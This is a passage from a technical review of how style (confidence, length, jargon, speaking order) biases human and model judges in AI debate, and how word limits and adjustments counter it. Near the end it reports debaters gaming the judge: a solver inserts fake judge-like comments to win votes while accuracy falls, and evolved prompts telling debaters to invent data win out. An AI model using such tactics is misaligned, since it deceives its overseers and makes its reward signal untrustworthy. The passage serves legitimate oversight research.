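An analyst who knows the score's reliability can undo the shrinkage by dividing the estimate by that reliability. Here, both are 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 1. The analyst can measure reliability by having two people rate the same speeches independently. If their errors are unrelated and of similar size, the correlation between their ratings is the reliability of a single rating.

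The repaired coefficient of 1.0 works well for ranking debaters over many debates, because it removes the bias and the random errors average out. In a single debate, subtracting 1.0 times the score also subtracts all of that score's error, so the shrunken coefficient of 0.6 is better even though it leaves part of the bias. With the variances above, and assuming neither side is more confident on average, the typical error from confidence in a single debate is 0.77 log-odds without correction, 0.63 with a coefficient of 1.0 and 0.49 with a coefficient of 0.6.

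### When a hedge is part of the claim

The main objection to adjusting for confidence is that a hedge is part of the debater's claim. "The bridge will probably hold" and "the bridge will certainly hold" are different claims. If the bridge collapses, the second was wrong, but the first may have been a reasonable estimate. Setting confidence equal on both sides therefore means estimating how the judge would have voted if a debater had made a different claim.

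Adjusting for confidence as a style feature can discard useful information. Suppose Alice says a bridge is 70% likely to be safe, and Bob, who has independent evidence, says it is 95% likely to be unsafe. Both are well calibrated. Alice's statement gives odds of 7 to 3 that the bridge is safe, and Bob's gives odds of 19 to 1 that it is unsafe. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are about 8 to 1 that the bridge is unsafe, or about 89%. A judge who ignored how sure Alice and Bob were would lose this reason to favour Bob.

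The objection also applies to paired rendering, which assumes that two versions of an argument are equally good. Replacing "probably" with "certainly" makes an argument worse if the evidence supports only "probably". EMBER avoids this problem by adding the same kinds of markers to correct and incorrect answers, so a hedge there doesn't indicate which answer is right. The judge doesn't have this information, however. In ordinary text, hedged answers may be wrong more often, and a judge may be right to mark them down. Yin and colleagues tested a warning to ignore how confident the author sounds, but a judge that followed it would also ignore any evidence that hedging gives about correctness.

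The objection is weaker when the organiser assigns the sides. Bob then has to defend his answer whether or not he believes it, and he may say "certainly" because it wins votes.

One reply is to adjust only for confidence that the debater's record does not support:

unsupported confidence = stated certainty − share of the debater's past claims with that certainty that were right

This uses calibration, the match between how sure a debater says it is and how often it is right. For example:

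| | Alice says "probably" | Bob says "certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | 70% | 95% |
| Past claims of this kind that were right | 75% | 60% |
| Unsupported confidence | −5 points | +35 points |

The regression would have separate terms for unsupported confidence and for track record, and the analyst would remove only the effect of the first. Bob would lose the votes he won by exaggerating, and Alice would no longer lose votes for being modest. An organiser could also tell the judge before the verdict that Bob has been right 60% of the time when he says "certainly".

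Language-model debaters probably need such a check. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compares their writing with that of human experts and non-experts, and finds that the models' writing has a larger gap between the strength of the rhetoric and the confidence the claims deserve.

The data take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to check individual claims. Knowing which side of a debate was right is not enough, since the losing side also makes true claims. By checking 100 claims that a debater called certain, an analyst can estimate how often such claims are true to within about 10 percentage points. Doing this for five levels of certainty would take 500 claims per debater, and more if the debater's reliability varies by subject.

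The claims in the record also have to resemble those in the new debate. A debater can build a good record with easy claims, such as "the bridge is certainly made of steel", and then use "certainly" for a doubtful conclusion. The record should therefore separate conclusions from background facts. It should also include debates in which the debater defended wrong answers, in about the proportion expected in use, because the analyst won't know which side is right in a new debate.

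### Features that move together

Hedging is also hard to separate from length, because "It may be that" adds four words to a sentence and a longer speech has room for more markers of every kind. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. At the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions was 41% instead of 56%, but the model's stated confidence was 0.84 instead of 0.80. They point out that a penalty on length discourages hedging. A calibration record from before such training would overstate how far the model's claims can be trusted afterward.

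When two features rise and fall together, a regression cannot precisely separate their effects on the judge's choices. If their correlation is r, the margin of error of each coefficient is multiplied by 1 ÷ √(1 − r²). With 400 fairly even debates and uncorrelated features, the margin is about 0.20. If word count and number of hedges have a correlation of 0.9, the margin grows to 0.45. Two samples of debates scored by the same judge might then give coefficients of 0.5 for length and −0.1 for hedges in one sample, and 0.1 and 0.3 in the other.

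The sum of the two coefficients is much more stable, with a margin of about 0.20. The correction is therefore fairly reliable for a speech that is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's and has correspondingly more hedges. If the longer speech instead has one standard deviation fewer hedges, the correction depends on the difference between the coefficients, and its margin is 0.88. Such speeches are rare in the data, but a debater who has learned to write long, confident speeches would produce many of them.

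Measuring hedges per hundred words instead of counting them usually weakens their correlation with length. Another option is to combine correlated features into one score, but then their effects cannot be separated.

The correct side is a third variable that can move with the other two. An honest debater may hedge more because she reports the limits of her evidence, and her qualifications also make her speech longer. Suppose the judge subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of whichever side hedges more, and defending the truth adds 0.85. If the correct side hedges more in 80% of debates, the side that hedges more wins 51% of the time:

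0.8 × 59% + 0.2 × 21% = 51%

A regression without a term for the correct side would show little effect of hedging on the judge's votes. The analyst would then make almost no correction, and honest debaters would keep losing votes for their caution. As with length, adding the term recovers the true effect, here the penalty of 0.5, unless the correct side always hedges more. In that case, an experimenter would have to set each side's confidence.

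## Detective-story debates in which only one side's style was changed

Experimenters can set each side's style by having debates written for the experiment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this with short detective stories. In every debate, one side accuses the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers changed how one side argued, left the other side's speeches alone, and compared the verdicts of people who read different versions.

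### Seventeen versions of each debate

The experiment uses four stories from a collection of mysteries with known solutions. In one, a hostess finds her diamond necklace missing after a party. One side correctly accuses Fiona, whose pointed heels marked the bedroom carpet, while the other accuses Colonel Barrow, a clumsy guest in a baggy suit.

Each debate has six turns, and Side A always speaks first. Both sides describe the case, then make their accusations, then rebut the other side's accusation. A content plan sets the facts for each turn, and a style plan controls the wording. For each story, a language model wrote a baseline debate with no special style. It then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

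- Verbosity adds a second supporting reason, with its own facts and explanation.
- Jargon describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- Anchoring picks out one early fact and measures all later evidence against it.
- Fallacies rest the case on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.

Each intervention appears on Side A and on Side B, in two versions, so there are 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

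Liu and colleagues had each rebuttal answer the planned accusation instead of the opponent's exact words, so that the unchanged replies would still fit the rewritten speeches. But the opponent of a verbose debater still gives the baseline rebuttal, which was not written to answer the reason the verbose debater added.

The study recruited 400 people online as judges and excluded those who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369. Each judge read one debate, without the story, and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit. Of the 369, 297 read a manipulated debate and 72 read a baseline debate.

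### The signed predictor

The main regression has one style feature:

log-odds that a reader picks Side A = α + β × X

X is +1 if the intervention is on Side A, −1 if it is on Side B, and 0 in a baseline debate. α covers any general advantage for Side A, including any from speaking first. The style coefficient β is the amount the intervention adds to a side's log-odds of winning.

The style change has to be tested on each side in turn. Suppose readers pick the culprit 60% of the time in baseline debates, but only 50% of the time when the false side uses jargon. The jargon may have won votes for the false side, or it may have confused readers so that they guessed. Debates in which only the true side uses jargon separate the two explanations. If jargon wins votes, accuracy should rise to about 69%. If it confuses readers, accuracy should fall to 50% again, and β will be zero.

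The style change is applied to the true side in exactly half of the manipulated debates and to the false side in the other half. This also breaks the link between style and truth that can distort a style coefficient in ordinary debates, so β does not include an advantage for being right.

Liu and colleagues estimated α at 0.45 and β at 0.37:

| Debates | Readers | Picked Side A | Predicted by the regression |
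|---|---|---|---|
| Side A manipulated | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Baseline | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side B manipulated | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The reported effect is half the difference between the first and last predictions. It is a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002).

The regression fits the baseline debates poorly. Compared with those debates, the interventions seem to have helped Side B by 21 points and hurt Side A by 4. The baseline figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so this difference between the sides may be due to chance. But the regression assumes that an intervention helps both sides equally in log-odds, and these data do not support that assumption well.

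Average accuracy hardly changed, because the interventions helped the true side as often as the false one. The published counts imply that readers were right in 51% of baseline debates and 52% of manipulated ones.

### The four interventions separately

| Intervention | Readers | Shift toward the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
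| Anchoring | 74 | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single intervention has a statistically significant effect, and the four estimates do not differ detectably from one another (p = 0.96). The experiment is therefore evidence that these interventions have an effect as a group, but it doesn't establish that verbosity increases a side's votes.

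Readers who could say afterwards which side was manipulated had picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may discount an argument when they recognise the bias in it. However, readers answered that question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the manipulated side found the culprit about as often as the others (52% against 51%).

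### Speaking order

Readers were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In baseline debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first, and say that their balanced design rules out confounding.

The side accusing the real culprit speaks first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so differences between the stories could explain an apparent effect of speaking order. Among readers who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first two stories and 51% and 29% in the others. If order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, the side accusing the real culprit would still speak first in the two easiest stories one time in six. The reported p-value, below 0.001, assumes independent readers and does not account for this possibility.

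Showing half of the readers the same speeches in the opposite order would settle the question. Reversing the order would probably work here because the rebuttals answer accusations planned in advance. It doesn't work in an ordinary sequential debate because the second speaker replies to what the first has just said, as Carro and colleagues explain in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*.

That study found the opposite order effect. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, sequential debates favoured the second speaker, who has an extra chance to attack and the last word. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that GPT-4 tended to pick the side that spoke last as the winner. The second speaker has less of an advantage in the detective debates because neither rebuttal responds to the other.

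The result also depends on whether a separate judge or the models themselves decide the answer. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies groups of models that answer in turn and settle on the majority answer, without a judge. A strong model had more influence when it answered before two weaker ones than after them.

A judge may also prefer an answer because of its position on the page, regardless of what the debaters say. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17, which is consistent with chance. Khan and colleagues found similar position biases in people and GPT-4 Turbo, and a larger one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Swapping the speeches cancels out this preference only if both debaters write at the same time. In a sequential debate, α includes both this preference and any advantage of replying.

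*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, shows that in a simplified debate game the advantage of moving last is related to the smallest error the debate can have. It proposes as a rule of thumb that a debate probably does not favour the truth if reversing the order substantially changes the debaters' payoffs.

### Selected debates and added content

Liu and colleagues selected the 64 manipulated debates by their effect on language models, so the debates are not a random sample of verbose or jargon-filled arguments. Six models judged every debate first, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. They regenerated each rejected version until it passed. If the versions that sway models also sway people, the shift of 8.6 points is larger than the same instructions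 would produce without this filter.

The filter may not select very strongly, though, because some ineffective versions would pass by chance. Suppose that a rewrite has no effect, that the six models split three to three on the baseline debate, and that each model contradicts its earlier verdict 10% of the time. The rewrite then passes about 20% of the time:

(1 − 0.9³) × 0.9³ ≈ 0.20

After about five attempts, one such rewrite would be in the collection. The human verdicts are better evidence of an effect than the models', because people took no part in the selection.

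Another problem with the verbosity result is that readers may have responded to an added reason instead of the added length. The verbose accusation grows from three sentences to five and the rebuttal from five to seven, and the new sentences contain another reason and its evidence. In the necklace story, the plan's additional argument against the Colonel is that his suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. One reader who saw a verbose case against him found that side more persuasive because it mentioned the pockets, which were a relevant fact even though the Colonel was innocent.

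Anchoring slightly changes the content plan, and fallacies change the reasoning. Jargon is the closest to a pure change of style, and the interval for its effect includes zero.

### The six model judges

Liu and colleagues planned to compare people with models, but dropped the comparison and published the models' verdicts in an appendix. The table below counts those verdicts. In half of the 64 manipulated debates, the changed side is the one a given model rejected at baseline, so each model had 32 chances to switch.

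| Judge | Correct baseline verdicts, out of 4 | Switches to the manipulated side, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 24 |

GPT-5.4 identified the culprit in all four baseline debates but picked the innocent suspect in 23 of the 32 debates where the false side had the intervention. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right in only half of the baseline debates and rarely changed its verdict. The filter inflates the counts in general, since a debate had to change at least one model's verdict to be included. It is less likely to explain a gap as wide as 4 versus 24, although each model has only one baseline verdict per story, and an unlucky verdict affects eight of that model's 32 debates.

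Overall, the models favored the side whose style was changed in 75% of their verdicts, and people did so in 59% of theirs. This difference doesn't show that models are more susceptible to style than people, because the debates were chosen for their effect on these same models.

The models also did not share people's apparent preference for the first speaker, Side A. They picked Side A in 9 of 24 baseline verdicts (38%), while people picked it 71% of the time. This difference is suggestive at most, because there were only four baseline debates.

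Other studies give reasons not to apply results from human judges to model judges. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged 70.1% of cases correctly and ordinary model judges 69.8%, but two judges with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people and models judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, and GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. People started lower partly because about half were chosen for holding a false belief about the topic.

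An experimenter can reuse the signed predictor with any judge, but has to estimate α and β again for each one.

### Checking a length correction against manipulated debates

Manipulated debates could test whether a style adjustment removes the right amount. For length, an analyst would:

1. estimate the length coefficient, c, from ordinary debates, with terms for speaking order and the correct side;
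2. count the words that the intervention adds to one side in the manipulated debates;
3. multiply the two to predict the shift in log-odds;
4. estimate the actual shift, β, from the verdicts on the manipulated debates, and compare.

For example, suppose c is 0.5 per 100 words and the verbose speeches are 80 words longer. (The minimum reading times imply that whole debates run from about 610 to 830 words, so 80 is plausible.) The predicted shift is 0.4 log-odds, or 9.4 percentage points when α is 0.45, which is close to the observed 11.1. If c is 1.5 per 100 words, the predicted shift is 1.2 log-odds, or about 26 points, which is much too high. In that case, long speeches in the ordinary debates probably won partly because they contained better evidence.

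An analyst cannot estimate c from Liu and colleagues' four baseline debates, because they provide only four differences in length, each tied to one story. The analyst would need a separate set of ordinary debates with the same kind of judge.

The test also requires a change that adds words without adding a reason, as in paired rendering. With the present verbose speeches, the prediction could match the result even if the judge is indifferent to length. This could happen if long speeches win ordinary debates because of their extra reasons and the verbose speeches also win because of an extra reason. The correction would then predict the verdicts well but still remove credit for substance.

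Adding jargon to one side's argument is another way to test a length correction. If the jargon leaves the word count about the same, the correction predicts almost no shift in the judge's verdicts, and any shift is bias that the correction cannot remove.

### How large the test would have to be

Even with a suitable intervention, a study of this size could reject only a very poor correction. The interval for the effect of verbosity runs from −0.8 to 22.3 points. If the added length is 80 words, every coefficient from zero to about 1.25 per 100 words predicts an effect within that interval, so an analyst could not tell whether the correction should be zero, the estimated amount or nearly twice that.

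Pooling all four interventions narrows the interval to 2.9 to 14.2 points. This rules out a correction that predicts no shift, but not one that predicts a shift of 4.3 points, half the estimated effect. The pooled estimate also doesn't test length adjustment alone, because it includes the effects of jargon and fallacies, which a length coefficient cannot predict.

The published standard error for verbosity is 5.8 points with 72 readers. If the true shift is 11 points and a poor correction predicts 5.5, a study would need about 310 readers of verbose debates to reduce the margin of error to the 5.5-point difference, and about 630 to have an 80% chance of rejecting the correction. These numbers assume the analyst knows c exactly, so the real requirement is higher.

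A model judge can produce thousands of verdicts cheaply, but having it reread the same 16 verbose debates soon stops helping. Suppose the true shift varies from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over 16 debates then has a margin of error of about 7 points, however often the judge reads each one. Reducing the margin to 4 points takes about 54 debates. They should come from many stories, because debates about the same story share its evidence and difficulty.

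## Word limits and verified quotes set before the debate

An organiser who gives both debaters the same word limit may not need a length correction. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 set such limits and also checked the debaters' quotations. Both used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long texts. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge had to rely on what they wrote.

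### Limits on characters and quotations in 2023

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate each other. Most of the debaters were members of a university debate team. They could each write up to 750 characters per turn, roughly 125 words, and at most 250 of those characters could be quotations from the story. The site highlighted these quotations to show the judge that they were genuine. In one round, the two sides together could quote about 1.8% of an average story. The judge decided when to end the debate and lost a few points for each extra round.

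For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants had twice the debaters' limits, so the judge could read up to the same amount of text per round in both formats. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to show a difference between the formats.

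The limits made speeches similar in length but not in their use of evidence. These are averages per round:

| | Characters written (limit 1,500) | New quotation (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|
| People debating | 1,319 | 362 |
| GPT-4 debating | 1,188 | 127 |
| People as consultants | 1,004 | 402 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 926 | 169 |

GPT-4 wrote 90% as much as the human debaters but quoted only about a third as much new text. It often repeated itself, and 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

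Style still influenced some verdicts. Judges got only about 25 of the human debates wrong. They relied on superficial behaviour in 13% of these and fell for rhetoric in 8%, or two or three debates each. More often, in 46%, the honest debater left out important evidence.

### Enforcing a word limit on models

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and at first had trouble telling better arguments from longer ones. A critic's suggestions raised a debater's win rate but also lengthened its arguments. To measure the effect of length, they ran a tournament in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' ratings rose with length.

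They then set a maximum of 150 words per argument and 900 words for a debate of three rounds. Models often miss a word target, so a program enforced the limit:

1. The prompt asks the debater for 100 words.
2. The debater writes three drafts for every one that the experiment needs.
3. The program rejects drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.
4. If too few drafts remain, it fills the gap with rejected ones, cutting any that are too long and marking the cut.

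Lengths still varied within the permitted range. GPT-4 Turbo stayed close to 100 words, but other models varied more, and debaters that used a critic tended to write more. At the extremes, one side could write 150 words per round and the other 70, a difference of 240 words over three rounds. If every 100 extra words added 0.5 to a side's log-odds of winning, the longer side would win 77% of otherwise even debates. Such a gap is unlikely between two copies of one model, but longer arguments could still have an advantage in a tournament between different models.

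With these limits and the quote checker described below, debate gave the highest accuracy for both kinds of judge:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%. These results come from 2023 models. The experiment did not compare the same debates with and without a word limit, so it does not show how much the limit contributed.

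Khan and colleagues also tried arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words with human judges. Accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across their series of experiments, which also varied the models, prompts and questions. Human judges therefore don't seem to need a particular length.

### What a verified quote guarantees

In these debates, the debater puts tags around each quotation. A program then searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified otherwise. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

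Khan and colleagues found that labelling quotes as verified or unverified at first had little effect on the model judge. In finished transcripts for 150 questions, they relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified without changing the words, and accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they relabelled. After they rewrote the prompt to explain the verification system more explicitly, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were unverified and low when the correct side's were. They still list accepting unverified quotes among the biases of model judges.

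A verified quote can still mislead, because the program checks only that the words occur in the story. Suppose the story contains the sentence "It was not true that the captain had sold the map." A debater could quote "the captain had sold the map" and pass the check. The opponent can quote the whole sentence in reply, but this uses up part of her word limit. The check would also reject an honest quotation that leaves out a few words in the middle.

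As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo was most accurate when debaters could present only quotes, less accurate when they could add arguments, and least accurate when they had arguments without quotes. Allowing only quotes also limits style very strictly, since it removes the debaters' own wording. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because human readers find them more natural.

Relying on quotes puts some true answers at a disadvantage. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen quotes poorly. In 26%, quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer, for example because the story only implied it.

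The quote checker is also less useful when the judge can see the source. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge sees a programming problem or a visual puzzle together with a proposed answer, so it can check a critic's objections itself, though it does not always do so. Adding a critic improved the judge's assessments for three of five pairs of models. For the other two, the judge checked the answer much less often when there was a critic, and treated the critic's objection as evidence in itself.

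### Limits in 2025 and 2026

Four debate studies from these two years set limits between 50 and 200 words per turn. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, allow 150 words per argument and 600 per transcript, enough for two full-length arguments from each side. They say they do this to control the amount of information and reduce the judge's preference for length. Carro and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to stay within 100 words per turn to keep human judges' attention, whereas their 2025 study of contested questions had asked for about 200. Kenton and colleagues limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words during training but do not limit solutions.

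An organiser can also limit the number of turns. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became clearly less accurate after the second.

### A neutral truth against a confident falsehood

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, April 2025) tested how the word limit affects the judge, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. One debater explained the correct answer neutrally, and the other defended a false answer forcefully and without expressing doubt. Each wrote once, under a shared limit that ranged from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. The same model played both debaters and the judge, and the experiment covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion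 parameters.

The main measure weights each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted error = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. If its confidence is 0.5 in each wrong verdict and 0.8 in each correct one, the weighted error is 15 ÷ 71, or 21%. If it were equally confident in every verdict, the weighted error would be 30%. The weighted error can therefore fall without any change in the number of wrong verdicts.

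For most models, the weighted error was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out details the judge needs, while longer ones give the confident side more room for rhetoric. Above 120 words, the error rose again for Mistral 7B, stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, and rose slightly by 300 words for the Llama and Granite models. A limit that suits one judge may therefore be too high for another.

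Regardless of answer length, the models usually gave higher probabilities to their correct verdicts than to their wrong ones. Phi-4's reported confidence in its mistakes also stayed fairly high, whereas Llama's and Qwen's fell as the answers grew longer.

Both sides always had the same word limit, so the experiment varied the total length of the debate instead of the difference in length between the sides. It therefore provides no style coefficient for length. The confident side may still have written more at a limit of 300 words, because the prompt asked the neutral side to be concise.

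### Limits and later adjustment compared

| | Limit set in advance | Adjustment after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Both sides can make their case within the limit | The coefficient measures the effect of style alone |
| Information lost | Evidence that does not fit | None from the speeches, but evidence may lose credit |
| Effect on a single debate | Makes the lengths nearly equal | Subtracts an average effect, which may be wrong for this debate |
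| If the choice turns out to be wrong | The debate has to run again | The analyst can recalculate |

Neither method stops debaters from seeking an advantage in other ways. A word limit makes it more valuable to fit many claims into few words. Bob can write "The bridge is rusted, overloaded and uninspected", which makes three claims in seven words, while Alice may need a sentence to refute each one. A regression that adjusts only for length doesn't capture this advantage either. Debaters can also win votes through emphasis or by choosing misleading quotes.

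Reedi and colleagues provide some evidence of such a shift. They repeatedly kept the debate prompts that won the most votes and had a model write variants of them. In one run with a small model, prompts based on rational argument led for much of the time, but prompts based on deception, such as an instruction to invent data, overtook them in the last two of 20 generations despite the word limit. In another run, prompts that won more votes also tended to produce higher judge accuracy, so the pressure to persuade was not always harmful.

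### When the truth takes longer to explain

A word limit does the most harm when the correct answer needs more words than the error. Suppose an honest debater has four pieces of evidence, each of which takes 50 words and adds 0.5 to her log-odds of winning. Her rival has one plausible but false claim, which takes 50 words and adds 1.0 to his log-odds. The judge also adds 0.5 log-odds per 100 words for length alone.

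| Rule | Honest side's lead on substance | Remaining effect of length | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or adjustment | 1.0 | +0.75 | 85% |
| Correct adjustment | 1.0 | 0 | 73% |
| Adjustment with a coefficient twice too large | 1.0 | −0.75 | 56% |
| Limit of 100 words, which both sides use up | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Under a 100-word limit, the honest debater can present only two pieces of evidence, which are worth no more than her rival's claim. A later adjustment can't recover the other two, because the judge never read them. In this case, even the adjustment with the wrong coefficient does better than the word limit.

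The limit works well if it leaves enough room for the evidence. Suppose the rival pads his claim to 400 words. Without a limit, the extra 200 words give him 1.0 log-odds, and the honest debater's chance of winning falls to 50%. A limit of 200 words would restore it to 73%. But the organiser would have to know roughly how much space the evidence needs, which is hard when nobody knows the answer. Rerunning some debates with a higher limit would show whether verdicts change when both sides have more room.

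### Estimating style effects under a limit

A strict limit makes a length coefficient almost impossible to estimate, because the regression has hardly any differences in length to learn from. In fairly even debates, the margin of error of the coefficient per 100 words is roughly:

3.9 ÷ (s × √n)

Here n is the number of debates, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length between the two sides, in hundreds of words. With 400 debates and a standard deviation of 100 words, the margin is about 0.2. If a word limit reduces the standard deviation to 10 words, the margin grows to about 2, and returning the margin to 0.2 would take 40,000 debates. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this lack of variation a violation of positivity.

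The analyst loses little by leaving out the length term here. If the judge adds 0.5 log-odds per 100 words, a difference of 10 words changes the win probability by only about one percentage point. Subtracting an estimate with a margin of 2 would probably do more harm. The missing coefficient matters only if the organiser later removes the limit and wants to correct for length.

Other features can still vary under a word limit. In Michael and colleagues' debates, for example, people and GPT-4 wrote similar amounts but quoted very different amounts. An analyst could therefore estimate the effect of quotation, hedges or confident tone in debates of equal length.

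But a fixed length changes what some of these coefficients mean. If every speech has exactly 150 words, a debater who quotes 30 more words has to write 30 fewer of her own. The regression can estimate the effect of replacing argument with quotation, but not the effect of adding quotation to the same argument.

### Randomly assigned budgets

A mixed design could keep the benefits of a limit and still measure the effect of length. What follows is a proposal, not a description of a published experiment. Most debates would have one common limit. In the rest, the organiser would randomly assign a word budget to each side:

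1. For each side separately, draw a budget of 100 or 200 words, regardless of who is debating and which answer is correct.
2. Require each speech to use most of its budget, so that the lengths really differ.
3. Fit the regression to the difference in assigned budgets, with terms for speaking order and the correct side.
4. Divide the result by the average difference in actual length to get an effect per word.

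Drawing word limits at random removes the main problem with ordinary debates, which is that a debater may write more because she has a better case. The regression uses the assigned limits rather than actual word counts because a debater with little to say may not reach her limit.

Suppose debaters write 95 words on average with the small budget and 170 with the large one, and the side with the larger budget wins 60% of otherwise even debates. The 75 extra words raise that side's log-odds of winning by about 0.41, or roughly 0.54 per 100 words. If half the debates have equal budgets by chance, distinguishing an effect of this size from zero takes about 190 debates.

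This estimate includes the value of any evidence in the extra words, so subtracting all of it could over-correct. Comparing the correct and incorrect sides helps to separate the two effects. For example:

| Budgets | Correct side wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | 0.85 |
| Correct side has more | 86% | 1.82 |
| Incorrect side has more | 61% | 0.45 |

The correct side gains 0.97 from the larger budget, but the incorrect side gains only 0.40. If the judge rewards length itself equally on both sides, and the incorrect side's extra words do not weaken its case, then length accounts for at most 0.40 of the correct side's gain, and at least 0.57 comes from what it said with the extra words. In this example, telling the two sides' gains apart would take about 1,000 debates on questions with known answers.

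The closest precedent is Khan and colleagues' tournament, which assigned debaters lengths of 100, 200 or 300 words but paired them by their standing instead of drawing a word budget for each debate. In their short and long debates with human judges, both sides had the same limit, so those debates cannot show how a length advantage affects the verdict.

An analyst could use the estimate from the random budgets to correct for the small differences in length that remain in the main debates. The estimate would be less reliable for speeches far outside the tested range. The effect of going from 100 words to 200 is a poor guide to the effect of going from 200 to 1,000, where the judge may start to lose track of the argument.

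## Style-adjusted verdicts as a training reward for debaters

Debaters trained on verdicts will adapt to any correction of those verdicts. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed account of how debaters learn to exploit a judge. They did not adjust the verdicts for style, but their results show which problems an adjusted reward would have to solve.

### A critic that won by writing more

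Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, share the judge's eight votes. Both are the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Kenton and colleagues trained it on competition mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is weaker and stays the same throughout. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

In the baseline, the judge votes on Alice's solution alone, without Bob. Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, or imitated a Bob who could find no errors. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

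A real Bob has a reason to point out Alice's errors. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in a blog post that accuracy collapsed in these runs. If Bob gets nearly all the votes whatever Alice writes, her reward is close to zero for both right and wrong answers, which gives her little to learn from.

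The paper attributes Bob's wins to the judge's bias toward length. It gives no word counts or win rates for these runs, so some of his advantage may have come from the content of the extra words.

### What the word limits achieved

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to any excess. The table shows the highest accuracy that Alice reached on problems outside the training set:

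| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, debate with a word limit | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The debate figure pools runs at the three word limits and a run with a different prompt, all of which gave similar results. The paper estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

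Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak in debate but declined in the baseline. Without an answer key, a developer could not tell when the baseline's accuracy had peaked and would probably train for too long.

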